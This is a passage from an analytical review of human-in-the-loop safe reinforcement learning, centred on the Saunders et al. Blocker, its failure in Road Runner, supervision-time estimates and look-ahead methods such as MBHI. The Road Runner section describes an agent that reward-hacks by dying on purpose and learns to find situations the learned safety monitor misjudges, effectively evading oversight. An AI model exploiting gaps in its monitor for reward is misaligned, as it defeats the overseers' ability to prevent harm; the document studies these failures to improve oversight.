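Later work has found that newer algorithms forget too. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated robot arm to do household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. When the task changed, an agent using a standard safe-learning algorithm broke the rule about the mug more often, although the rule had not changed. A method designed to preserve old knowledge avoided this but completed only 14% of the tasks, while the standard algorithm completed 85%. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports forgetting across several reinforcement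 learning methods in models that process both images and text.

A replay buffer helps in some cases. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four ways of parking, one after another. Two of the three algorithms lost earlier skills, while the third kept them for as long as its replay buffer held enough examples.

### The same Blocker with other agents

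The Pong Blocker learned from a human who was watching one A3C agent. Saunders and colleagues then used it to oversee several others:

- A3C agents with different network designs and training settings
- a Double DQN agent
- an A3C agent that they had previously trained on a modified version of Pong, where entering the forbidden zone earned a positive reward.

The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game. Double DQN is a useful test because it learns and explores differently from A3C. The agent that had learned to seek out the zone is a harder test because it initially has a strong preference for the actions the Blocker has to stop. It should also attempt catastrophic actions far more often than an agent that has learned to stay away, which partly makes up for the small number of attempts in the main experiment.

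Based on this test, Saunders and colleagues describe the Blocker as robust to adversarial agents. However, the agent had learned to head for the zone in a game without blocking, rather than to search for situations that the Blocker would misjudge, and Pong may have very few of these.

The paddle can enter the zone only by moving down from just above it. In the draft's measurements, the Blocker has to block "down" at distances just above 20 and allow it again from about 23, so that the agent can play freely. As long as it blocks "down" there, no agent can get any closer, and the Blocker never has to classify the positions that were missing from its training data. Whether "down" is catastrophic doesn't depend on where the ball and the opponent's paddle are.

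The Blocker therefore has to make almost the same decision for a new Pong agent as for the old one. In Road Runner the agent can die in many different places, and after 16 million frames it found one where an early version of the Blocker failed to stop it from dying.

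## Why the blocker failed in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that the Coyote chases along a desert road. The bird earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote. The player starts with three lives, and the Farama Foundation's *Road Runner* page lists many ways to lose one. The Coyote can catch the bird, pick it up in a rocket or shoot it with a cannon. A truck or a falling rock can hit the bird, and it can step on a land mine or fall off a cliff.

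On Level 1, any lost life counted as a catastrophe. The bird can easily avoid the Coyote by running away, but the two can meet in many different places, so the pictures the Blocker has to recognise vary much more than in Pong.

### Why dying raises the score

An agent can earn more points in Road Runner by dying at a precise moment on Level 1. It then has to repeat part of the level, where it collects points again. If it survives, it moves on to Level 2, which takes a long time to master and earns agents fewer points.

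Suppose the agent gets 1,000 points from the repeated stretch but usually only 300 on Level 2 before it loses a life (both numbers are invented). It then scores more by losing a life on Level 1 than by losing it on Level 2. It could score even more by becoming good at Level 2, but it gets little practice there because it keeps returning to Level 1. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning that small changes in how the agent plays lower its score even though a very different way of playing would raise it. They add that a human player would never get stuck there.

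Researchers already knew about this behaviour. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) defines a score exploit as a strategy that maximises the score without achieving the game's stated objective, and lists Road Runner among eight Atari games where simple random exploration finds one. According to *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner with an exploit that looks very different from human play.

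In Road Runner, unlike in Pong, the agent can earn extra points by causing the catastrophe. The penalty for a blocked action is large enough to cancel this incentive, but when the Blocker misses a fatal action, the agent receives no penalty and keeps the points.

### The failure after 16 million frames

Saunders and colleagues trained an early version of the Blocker on 20,000 frames and then let it take over from the human. The death rate was very low at first, apart from a few spikes, and the Blocker stopped the usual score exploit. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight, which died about once every 200 frames.

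Videos of the game showed that the agent had found another score exploit. It moved along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The top of the screen looks different from the agent's other positions, and Saunders and colleagues presume this is why the Blocker misjudged it. In preliminary experiments, agents had found other ways to get past an even earlier Blocker.

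Saunders and colleagues describe the agent as performing a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a classifier to make a mistake. Researchers usually construct such inputs on purpose, but the agent found them by trying different actions. It was penalized when the Blocker stopped a death, so it attempted those deaths less often, and it learned to repeat the ones the Blocker missed because they could earn it extra points.

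The Blocker failed to prevent these deaths because it did not classify the situation as dangerous, not because of delay. The deaths were locally avoidable. The bird stood in the corner while the Coyote approached, and it would have survived if it had moved away before the Coyote touched it, so the Blocker could have intervened in time.

### Twenty minutes of corrections

After the failure, Saunders and colleagues looked through the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The table shows how many deaths each rate would produce over 16 million frames if it stayed constant.

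| Overseer | Deaths per frame | Frames per death | Deaths in 16 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 | 80,000 |
| Early Blocker | 0.002 | 500 | 32,000 |
| Retrained Blocker | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,600 |

The early Blocker's average is lower than the rate with no oversight, presumably because the average includes the long period before the agent found the corner. By the end, the two rates were almost equal.

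The retrained Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 50 compared with no oversight, but 1,600 deaths is still far from HIRL's goal of zero. A low average is also weak evidence of what will happen later in training, since the early Blocker had a good record for 16 million frames before the agent found its weakness.

Twenty minutes for 20,000 frames is 0.06 seconds per frame, so the researchers cannot have rechecked every frame. One of their two methods was to look for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the human's label. This saves a lot of time, but it misses any mistake that the Blocker has learned to copy, because the Blocker and the label then agree.

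### Which cause does the evidence support?

The Blocker may have failed because some labels were wrong, because the training data was missing some situations, or because the reward led the agent into situations where the Blocker made mistakes. All three may have contributed.

Saunders and colleagues corrected some of the labels on the same frames and got a Blocker that let through far fewer deaths, which is good evidence that wrong labels mattered. Labelling mistakes are easy to make in this game because the overseer has to decide in which frame waiting becomes fatal as the Coyote approaches a bird that is standing still, and neighbouring frames look almost the same.

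Training a neural network twice on the same data can produce two different classifiers. Saunders and colleagues do not report retraining the Blocker on the uncorrected labels, so some of the improvement after the labels were corrected may have come from retraining alone. The agent also explores partly at random, so an agent under the new Blocker may have been slower to find a way to gain reward by dying.

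It is harder to tell how much the missing situations mattered. The 20,000 training frames came from the start of training and were only about 0.1% as many as the agent played before it found the new exploit. If none of them showed a bird waiting in the top right corner, correcting the labels could not have added one. The repair may have worked so well either because the training data contained similar frames with wrong labels, or because the corrected labels helped the Blocker classify places it had never seen.

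The second is possible because the Blocker uses one threshold for the whole screen. If the overseer let a fatal action pass and the program stored it as safe, the Blocker would appear to make a false positive by stopping that action. This would give the researchers a reason to raise the threshold. Correcting the label removes that reason, and a lower threshold makes the Blocker more cautious everywhere, including in the corner. Saunders and colleagues do not say which frames they corrected or whether the threshold changed, so their results do not show whether this happened.

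The remaining deaths could also have other causes. The Blocker's input is a single frame, which shows where the Coyote is but not how fast it is moving, while the agent's network has a memory of earlier frames. The Blocker also never blocks the action with the lowest danger score, so it may have allowed some fatal actions that it had scored as dangerous.

The timing of the deaths is evidence that reward played a part. During the early spikes, the Blocker was already missing some deaths, but the agent's score fell when the death rate rose, and the spikes ended. The death rate rose again after 16 million frames, when the agent learned an exploit in which dying increased its score. The Blocker therefore had weaknesses before the agent began to gain reward from one. Reward explains why the agent returned to the corner so often, but it doesn't explain why the Blocker misjudged the corner.

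Putting the same faulty Blocker in a version of Road Runner where dying never earns extra points would directly test whether the reward was responsible for the failure. If it was, the agent should still stumble into the corner occasionally but should not keep going back. Saunders and colleagues did not report such a test. Their Pong agent that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone is not a substitute, because ordinary Pong did not reward it for getting past the Blocker.

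### Why the held-out test missed the problem

A Blocker can do well on held-out examples and still have a serious weakness. Suppose there are several ways of dying. Let q₁ be the share of the agent's fatal attempts that are of the first kind and m₁ the probability that the Blocker misses one of them, and so on for the other kinds. The overall share of attempts that the Blocker misses is

q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + q₃m₃ + …

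The held-out test estimates this sum for the beginner agent that produced the examples. Suppose that 999 of that agent's 1,000 fatal attempts are ordinary collisions on the road, which the Blocker always catches, and one is in the corner, where the Blocker always fails. The miss rate is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1, or 0.1%. If the agent later learns to make fatal attempts only in the corner, the miss rate rises to 0 × 0 + 1 × 1, or 100%, even though the Blocker hasn't changed.

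This is distribution shift caused by the agent's own learning, and it is worse than an accidental change in conditions. An accidental change, such as new colours in the game, might make the Blocker do better or worse, but an agent that gains from dying tends to shift towards the deaths that the Blocker misses. A larger test set from the same beginner would measure the 0.1% more precisely but would not show how the shares would change.

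Wrong labels can also inflate the test result, because the held-out labels come from the same overseers as the training labels. If the overseers repeatedly let one kind of fatal action pass, a Blocker that copies them is scored as correct on those examples. The researchers could find some of these mistakes by comparing the labels with the deaths the game records. They couldn't check blocked actions this way, because no one sees whether a blocked action would have killed the bird.

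More recent work has found a similar problem with learned reward models, which score an agent's behaviour instead of blocking it. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to open a particular drawer, using a reward model that separated successes from failures well overall. The success rate rose by about 10 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by about 11.

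### Bringing the human back

As a remedy, Saunders and colleagues propose bringing the human back for further oversight phases as the agent reaches new situations. In Road Runner, a person watching when the agent first went to the corner could have saved the bird and labelled the frames correctly.

Knowing when the human should return is difficult. Returning for 4.5 hours after every million frames would take 72 hours over 16 million frames. If the agent found a new exploit just after the human left, it could still die about 5,000 times before the next visit, assuming it died as often as an agent without oversight. To rule this out, the human would have to watch all 16 million frames, which would take 3,600 hours at the original oversight phase's pace of 20,000 frames in 4.5 hours.

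The agent's score would not be a useful warning, because the exploit raises it. A sudden increase in deaths would be a clear sign, but only after catastrophes had happened. In the *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders said that if new situations appear late in training, the human must either watch the whole time or return when a program detects them.

A program that detects new situations would have to be extremely reliable. Saunders and colleagues require that, for any new kind of catastrophe, it either block the action or make sure that a human is overseeing the agent. They suggest that in some environments the program could block every action that seems to lead somewhere unfamiliar and send it to a human to judge later. The human would not have to be ready at every moment, but the agent could not take the action in the meantime.

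The top right corner might be fairly easy for such a program to recognize because it looks different from the rest of the game. A fatal action in a scene that looked like ordinary running would be harder to detect. If the program missed it, the agent could learn to exploit that mistake just as it exploited the Blocker's.

Experiments with language models suggest that repeated retraining helps but may not be enough. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a larger model to simulate human judgements and retrained a reward model in each round on the language model's latest answers. The language model tended to exploit the reward model's errors less as the rounds went on, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds, but most methods improved less after the third round and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

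## How many hours of human supervision the scheme needs

Bringing the human back for every new situation would take a lot of time, and even a single oversight phase can last months. Saunders and colleagues worked out a formula for the human time required and concluded that HIRL, as they had built it, would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to richer environments such as Minecraft.

### The formula

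During the human oversight phase, the human judges one observation after another. Each observation is a state together with the action the agent proposes in it. If a judgement takes t_human seconds on average and the Blocker needs N_all of them, the total time C is

C = t_human × N_all

Most of these judgements concern safe actions. The Blocker also needs a certain number of catastrophic ones, N_cat, and the human has to wait for the agent to attempt them. If the agent attempts one catastrophe in every ρ observations on average, then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and

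C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. This matches the length of the oversight phase, but it isn't independent evidence for the formula, because all three numbers describe that same session. The formula is useful for working out how the supervision time changes when one of them changes.

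Faster judgements can save only a limited amount of time. Saunders and colleagues think a person will always need more than 0.1 seconds per observation, and at that speed the Pong session would still have taken 33 minutes. Larger savings have to come from ρ or N_cat. N_cat was small in Pong because the forbidden zone was a simple concept. In Road Runner, a training set of about the same size was not enough.

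### Why a safer agent takes longer to oversee

The untrained Pong agent constantly tried to enter the zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and then made only about one attempt in 100,000 frames. Saunders and colleagues consider what would have happened if the agent had been this careful from the start, for example because it had already trained in a similar game. Its designers might still want a Blocker, since they couldn't be sure the agent would be equally careful in the new game, but the human would have to wait about 600 times as long for each example.

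| Observations per catastrophe (ρ) | Wait for each example | Total for 120 examples | In eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 2.2 minutes | 4.4 hours | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 hours | 11 days | 33 |
| 100,000 | 22 hours | 111 days | 333 |

The middle row uses the higher rate of attempts from the draft in Evans's slides. The last row is the estimate by Saunders and colleagues, who round it to 110 days. These are 24-hour days of labelling, so one person working 40 hours a week would need about 15 months.

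That person would also have to stay alert for nearly three working days between catastrophic actions, and then recognise each one in under a second. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) lists fatigue, delays and cost as reasons why human supervision limits how long robots can train. In HIRL, a tired overseer also produces wrong labels for the Blocker.

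Each example also takes longer to collect as a run goes on, because the agent is learning from the vetoes. If the Pong Blocker had needed 240 catastrophes instead of 120, collecting them might have taken more than twice as long.

### Dangers the agent rarely reaches

A single average for ρ can hide large differences between kinds of catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. When the human stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it learned to stay to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the human saw no examples of it shooting them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples would have taken 70 hours.

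The researchers avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent at the centre or right of the screen. They alternated between these and the normal starting position during the oversight phase, which then took about 4.5 hours, and used only the normal position afterwards. This worked because they could put the agent anywhere and had noticed where it was not going. Moving a physical robot into each dangerous position may be slow or unsafe, and the overseer first has to know that the danger exists.

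Montezuma's Revenge is a harder case. The player explores connected rooms, and Carlson (2026), in *TopoExplore*, counts 24 in the first level, several of which the player needs keys to reach. Suppose the catastrophe is the agent walking off a ledge and dying. The human can collect examples only from rooms the agent has reached, and Saunders and colleagues thought the algorithms of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. They estimated that watching them all would take "at least a year".

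They do not give the time per frame behind this figure. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the figure implies 0.32 seconds per frame without breaks. At the 0.8 seconds the human needed in Pong, supervision would take 2.5 years around the clock, or about 11 years of ordinary working days.

The total would be lower if the human judged decisions instead of frames. Atari agents usually choose one action for every four frames, which is why *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates 400,000 frames with 100,000 decisions. At that rate, 100 million frames contain 25 million decisions. Judging them at 0.8 seconds each would still take 231 days around the clock, or nearly three years of working days, for one video game.

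### How much testing a reliable Blocker needs

The estimates so far cover only the examples needed to train the Blocker. The human also needs catastrophes to test it on. Saunders and colleagues did not calculate how many, so the following calculation is not theirs.

If the Blocker misses each catastrophe independently with probability p, the chance that it catches all n catastrophes in a test is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it catches them all, the test rules out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

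A perfect result on 120 test catastrophes therefore shows only that the miss rate is below about 2.5%. The test catastrophes must also differ from those in the training data, so collecting enough for even this weak result would double the length of the Pong session.

To show that the Blocker misses fewer than one catastrophe in 10,000, the human would need 30,000 test catastrophes. With the other values from Pong, this takes

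0.8 × 166 × 30,000 = 3,984,000 seconds

or about 46 days around the clock. A miss rate of one in 20,000, which would give the Blocker a 95% chance of stopping 1,000 attempts in a row, would take 92 days.

Even 46 days is optimistic. An agent that has learned to avoid the zone provides an example only every 22 hours, so to keep ρ at 166 the human would have to start again with an untrained agent about 250 times. Testing on an agent that already avoids the zone would take 76 years. The human would also have to be extremely reliable. If the human were the only safeguard during the test and missed one attempt in 1,000, about 30 of the 30,000 attempts would end in real catastrophes.

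The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and all come from one fixed distribution. As Abel and colleagues note, the agent's learning breaks this assumption, so a test on agents early in training gives an upper bound on the miss rate only for that stage. Even at that stage, many attempts are nearly identical, so 30,000 of them may provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent ones.

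### Ways of saving time

Saunders and colleagues suggest several techniques that might make the human's task feasible.

A Blocker that learns from fewer examples would lower N_cat. If 30 catastrophes had been enough in Pong, the oversight phase would have taken 1.1 hours. However, a smaller training set is likely to contain fewer unusual cases. The human would also need just as many test catastrophes as before to show that the Blocker was reliable.

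Abel and colleagues suggest creating more training examples by adding noise to real states or by generating artificial ones. This could go wrong in games where a few pixels separate a safe move from a catastrophic one, because the altered image might need a different label from the original.

**Explanations with labels.** The human could record why an action was catastrophic, for instance that the paddle was too low. The Blocker might then need fewer examples, which would lower N_cat, but giving the explanations would raise t_human. The extra time is small if the human explains only the vetoes. Suppose each explanation takes ten seconds and the number of catastrophes needed in Pong falls from 120 to 60 (both invented). The explanations would take ten minutes and save 2.2 hours. But one mistaken explanation could make the Blocker wrong about many situations.

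An agent that explores systematically and aggressively at first would attempt more catastrophes per hour, which lowers ρ. Saunders and colleagues add that it could practise finding them in a simulator beforehand. The Blocker still needs the same number of examples, so the human doesn't have to stop more attempts in total. But the attempts come closer together, and an overseer distracted for a minute might miss several.

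These examples may also differ from the catastrophes that an ordinary agent attempts later. In Pong this hardly mattered, because the same Blocker worked for agents that behaved very differently. The human could therefore avoid the 110 days by training the Blocker on a clumsy agent, then using it to oversee the careful one. This would be much riskier in a game like Road Runner.

**Querying the human selectively.** The human could take a break while the agent is far from danger, or in a region where the Blocker is already reliable. The human would then judge fewer observations per catastrophe, which lowers ρ in the formula. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human could return whenever the agent was about to enter a new room. To use an invented figure, suppose the human judged 20,000 observations in each of the 24 rooms on the first level, about as many per room as in the whole Pong session. At 0.8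 seconds each, this would take 107 hours instead of years.

The risk lies in the program that decides when to call the human, which has to be as reliable as the Blocker. Later theoretical work is about how often an agent has to ask for help.

A model-based agent might predict some catastrophes without attempting them. Later experiments measured how much a learned model can reduce human labelling.

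### Do faster learners change the estimate?

Saunders and colleagues also hoped for agents that learn from less experience. Such an agent would reach all the dangers in a game sooner, so the human would wait less time to see them. But it would also learn sooner to avoid the dangers it had already met, which would raise ρ.

In many Atari games, agents now need far less experience than they did in 2017. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained agents on 26 games for only 100,000 steps each, or about two hours of human play. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is average human performance, the agents averaged 0.96, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results.

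At 0.8 seconds per step, a person could watch all of one of these training runs in 22 hours. With HIRL, the human could therefore block catastrophic actions throughout training, and the Blocker would only have to take over afterwards. To provide 120 examples in that time, the agent would need to attempt a catastrophe at least once every 833 steps on average. An agent that learned to avoid the danger very quickly might make fewer attempts, leaving the Blocker with too few examples to replace the human.

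However, the 26 games do not include any that require advanced exploration, which is the reason Montezuma's Revenge was so expensive to oversee. Recent work on that game still uses very long runs:

- *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a method that achieves a non-trivial score within 20 million exploration steps, compared with 50 million for an older method. Judging 20 million steps at 0.8 seconds each would take 185 days around the clock.
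- Carlson allows 15 million steps for each exploration run, which would take 139 days.
- Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, use 400 million frames, or 100 million steps, for each exploration run. This would take 2.5 years. They then use another 15 to 20 billion frames to train an agent on what the search has found.

These runs do not show exactly how long an agent now needs to reach every ledge, because the researchers were mostly aiming for high scores. Mhammedi and Cohan's method reaches much higher scores than earlier ones, and may well pass through the first level long before the run ends. But it explores by letting simulated players die and restarting them from saved positions, so its results don't show that an agent could explore as quickly without dying. For games like this one, months or years of human time is still a reasonable estimate.

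Robotics researchers have greatly reduced how often a human needs to intervene. In *UniIntervene++*, a learned program either lets the robot continue or corrects it. Over five tasks, the human intervention rate averaged 0.77%, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which an operator corrects the robot during training. The earlier *UniIntervene* defines this rate as the share of the robot's steps during which a human intervenes.

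This rate doesn't measure how long the human has to watch. In Pong, the overseers vetoed one action in 166 (0.6%) but had to look at every action. *UniIntervene++* also keeps human takeover as a separate safety measure, so someone presumably still has to be present to take over. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that total human work can increase even as takeovers become rarer, because people may spend more time on demonstrations, labels, audits and approvals.

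## Experiments on delayed catastrophes and on blockers that look ahead

A veto is useless if it comes too late, however many hours a human spends watching. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Look Before You Leap* with PuckWorld, a simulated task in which a puck must slide to a target without entering a forbidden area in the middle. The puck moves at up to 0.025 units per step. In PuckWorld-L, it can change its speed by at most 0.002 per step, so it needs about 13 steps to stop from full speed, compared with one step in PuckWorld-H.

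In PuckWorld-H, the overseer can wait until the puck is about to enter the forbidden area and then block the move. In PuckWorld-L, a puck that reaches the edge of the area at full speed will enter it whatever action the overseer substitutes.

### What the human would have to label

A puck that moves at speed v and slows down by a at each step travels a distance of about v²/2a before it stops. At full speed in PuckWorld-L, this is

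0.025² / (2 × 0.002) ≈ 0.16

or a little more than six steps of travel at full speed. If the puck is heading straight for the forbidden area, the human has to make it brake or turn while it is still at least this far away. At half speed, the stopping distance is only about 0.04. A puck at a distance of 0.10 can therefore still stop in time at half speed but not at full speed, even though a still picture of the two situations would look the same.

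To label these situations correctly, the human has to notice the puck's speed, know how well it brakes and work out where it will end up. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker might not have learned such labels even from an expert, because its input was only one frame at a time.

The right label also depends on what the agent will do next. Suppose the puck is 0.20 from the edge and moving at full speed. Carrying on for one more step is harmless if the agent then brakes, but fatal if it carries on for several more. The human can block early and stop many safe actions, or wait and risk blocking too late. *MILE* (2025), which describes a method for training robots from human interventions, notes that people may wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control. Its model of when people intervene uses only the current state, so it cannot fully capture this judgement.

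The 2017 experiments did not test delayed catastrophes, so the case against HIRL here rests on this argument about timing and on the later comparison by Xu and colleagues, who used a modified version of HIRL.

### How MBHI looks ahead

Xu and colleagues call their method MBHI, for model-based reinforcement learning with human intervention. The human labels only the obstacle itself, and a learned model of the environment predicts whether the agent is going to hit it. The method works as follows:

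1. **Train several Blockers.** Four neural networks learn from the same human labels but start from different random settings. Each estimates the probability that a step is catastrophic.
2. **Learn how the environment behaves.** Another four networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Similar networks predict the reward and whether the episode will end.
3. **Imagine the future.** Before the agent acts, each model predicts what will happen if the agent keeps following its current policy. In PuckWorld-L, the prediction covers 10 steps.
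4. **Find the worst step.** The program averages the Blockers' scores at each imagined step, across all the predicted futures, and takes the highest average.
5. **Replace the action if necessary.** If this highest average reaches a threshold, which is 0.96 in PuckWorld, a planner chooses a different action.

Suppose the average scores for five imagined steps are 0.01, 0.02, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.98 (invented numbers). MBHI replaces the agent's action because the last score is above 0.96. HIRL would check only the first step and allow the action.

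The planner uses the same learned models. It samples 128 action sequences, predicts where each one leads and adjusts the sequences towards those with better results. A good sequence earns a high reward, has a low risk of catastrophe and stays far from states the human has labelled unsafe. The planner carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and the program checks again at the next step.

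Looking 10 steps ahead is enough, even though the puck needs 13 steps to stop, because the program simulates the puck continuing under its current policy, usually without braking. At full speed, the puck covers 0.25 in 10 steps, well over its stopping distance of 0.16, so the program detects the danger while there is still room to brake. By the same calculation, seven steps would be just enough for a puck heading straight for the obstacle.

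Averaging the scores lets an action go ahead if three Blockers give an imagined step a score of 1 and the fourth gives it 0.8, because the average is 0.95. Using the highest individual score would be safer but would also stop more safe actions.

MBHI also changes what the agent learns. Its penalty grows with the Blockers' estimate of danger, even if the program blocks nothing. In PuckWorld, the agent loses 0.5 points when the estimate is 0.5, but above 0.92 the program multiplies the penalty by 100, so the agent loses 95 points when the estimate is 0.95. It gets 100 points for reaching the target. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting states where the learned models' predictions differ, which helps to improve the models. The bonus shrinks near danger, so that the agent doesn't explore the obstacle.

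### Results on five simulated tasks

Xu and colleagues ran each experiment five times with different random seeds. They chose the look-ahead distance separately for each task.

| Task | Catastrophe | Steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| PuckWorld-H | The puck enters the forbidden area | 1 |
| PuckWorld-L | The puck enters the forbidden area | 10 |
| Reacher | A two-jointed arm touches a vertical bar | 8 |
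| Ant-Limit | A four-legged robot crosses one of two boundaries | 10 |
| Ant-Block | A four-legged robot hits an obstacle in its path | 10 |

Their version of HIRL succeeded in PuckWorld-H, the task they describe as locally avoidable, but failed in the other four tasks. MBHI came close to zero catastrophes in both versions of PuckWorld and greatly reduced them in the other tasks. It did not reliably eliminate them, so it did not meet HIRL's original standard.

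The HIRL version in this comparison differed from the original in several ways:

- The agent learned with STEVE, a method that uses a learned model of the environment, instead of A3C or Double DQN.
- It chose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to push, instead of a few buttons.
- Four Blockers replaced the single image classifier, and they received the next state as well as the current state and action.
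- The planner chose the replacement action, whereas the original used a fixed action or made the agent choose again.
- The program stored dangerous experience separately and trained on it as often as on safe experience, to prevent catastrophic forgetting.
- The human labelled only the obstacle as unsafe.

Most of these changes should have helped HIRL, but the last one put it at a disadvantage. A Blocker trained only on examples of the obstacle has no basis for blocking a fast puck some distance away. The experiment shows that checking one step ahead is not enough with these labels. A skilled person who intervened at the puck's stopping distance might have trained a Blocker that worked, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

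HIRL had far fewer catastrophes than STEVE alone, even on the tasks where HIRL failed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the separate store of dangerous experience. STEVE's catastrophes kept increasing after it had learned the task, much like those of the penalised agents in the Atari games.

An agent can have few catastrophes and still be unsafe. In Ant-Block, an agent trained with PPO, a common model-free method, had few catastrophes at first because it hadn't learned to walk as far as the obstacle. The number rose suddenly later in training.

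### What the labelling involved

The human took about 0.1 seconds per label, compared with 0.8 in Pong, because they didn't have to predict anything. Labelling lasted about three hours for PuckWorld and Reacher and five hours for the Ant tasks. At this speed, three hours would produce about 108,000 labels. Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent near the obstacle, and hid the penalty for catastrophes during labelling so that the agent would not quickly learn to stay away from the obstacle.

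These methods provide more examples of danger, but in a task like PuckWorld-L the human cannot prevent all of them. If the human marks only the obstacle, the puck may already be moving too fast to stop. Xu and colleagues say that the human can label a step before it takes effect, but that an agent cannot be rescued once it has taken such a step. They suggest saving labelling time by using existing records of accidents, which would also avoid new harm.

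Training the environment model may also require some risky experience. Its first data come from 100,000 frames of random actions, and the published algorithm includes no safety check at this stage.

### How far to look and how much to penalise

MBHI differs from the HIRL version by looking further ahead, giving graded penalties and rewarding exploration. In PuckWorld-H, both methods looked only one step ahead, yet MBHI learned faster, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the exploration bonus. So looking further ahead isn't necessarily why MBHI also learned faster in the other tasks.

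To isolate the effect of look-ahead, they varied its length in both versions of PuckWorld. Beyond a certain length, longer look-ahead prevented few additional catastrophes but required more computation. It also harmed the agent's performance less than they had expected, perhaps partly because MBHI doesn't block an agent merely for being near an obstacle. If the current policy will turn the agent away in time, MBHI doesn't intervene.

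They also removed the penalties. In theory, about a quarter of the puck's trips would cross the forbidden area if it never learned to go round. Each successful trip earns 100 points and each catastrophe loses 100, so the average would be

0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × (−100) = 50

The agents did better than this, but only because the Blockers made mistakes. When the puck entered the forbidden area, the agent received the environment's own penalty and learned from it. Results varied widely between runs, and the agents never found the best policy.

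Larger penalties close to the obstacle led to fewer catastrophes but made the task harder to learn. Xu and colleagues also tried applying the large penalty at lower danger scores. Below a certain score, this slowed learning without making the agent safer.

### A model that reduces catastrophes without testing delay

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) combined a planner that used a learned model of the environment with a model-free agent. The hybrid agent explored at random for 50 episodes to learn how the environment behaved. For the next 150 episodes, the planner simulated random sequences of actions and carried out the first action of the best one. The model-free agent then learned from the planner's successful attempts and continued training for 1,000 episodes. A human blocked unsafe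 actions only during the first 25 episodes, or up to 1,000 steps, after which a Blocker took over.

They tested the agent in two small grid worlds, one with fire squares and the other, Island Navigation, with water squares. They compared it with an agent that used an ordinary policy gradient method, the same type of algorithm as A3C.

| Agent | Catastrophes in the 4x4 grid world | Catastrophes in Island Navigation |
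|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 162 | 188 |
| Policy gradient with Blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid with Blocker | 7 | 22 |

The combination worked best in both worlds. In Island Navigation, the Blocker prevented few catastrophes for the ordinary agent but reduced the hybrid agent's total by 78%. The hybrid agent learned the task sooner, so it probably relied less on the Blocker.

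Prakash and colleagues also say that a Blocker trained on the planner's behaviour (the model-based Blocker) has higher recall (the share of catastrophic actions it catches) on average, but in their results its average recall was slightly lower, at 98% compared with 98.5% for the model-free Blocker. With 500, 750, 1,000 and 2,000 steps of human labels, the model-based Blocker's recall was 100%, 92%, 100% and 100%, and the model-free Blocker's was 98%, 100%, 96% and 100%. The model-based Blocker's advantage was that it stopped fewer safe actions. On average, about 83% of the actions it blocked were catastrophic, compared with 63% for the model-free Blocker.

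The catastrophe counts in the table come from runs with Blockers trained on 1,000 steps. In the held-out test for Island Navigation, the model-based Blocker caught every catastrophic action, but the hybrid agent had 22 catastrophes in training. The model-free Blocker caught 96% in its test, but the ordinary agent had 157 catastrophes. At a miss rate of 4%, 157 catastrophes would require about 3,900 attempts at catastrophic actions, an average of more than three per episode. Either the agent kept trying blocked actions, or the Blocker missed a larger share of them in training than in the test. Prakash and colleagues do not report the number of attempts.

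Neither grid world tests whether look-ahead prevents delayed catastrophes, because the agent moves one square at a time and can always avoid fire or water by not stepping into it. The Blocker still judges single actions, and only the planner looks ahead.

### Recognising a spill before it happens

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) later tested the same division of labour as MBHI on a real robot. They trained a classifier to recognise failures that a person could see in camera images, such as sweets spilled on a table, then used a learned model to find the earlier situations from which a spill was inevitable.

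Their method differs from MBHI in the future it considers. MBHI asks whether the agent will cause a catastrophe if it keeps following its current policy. Nakamura and colleagues ask whether *any* sequence of actions could still prevent one. They calculate a safety value V for each state s:

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max V(s′) }

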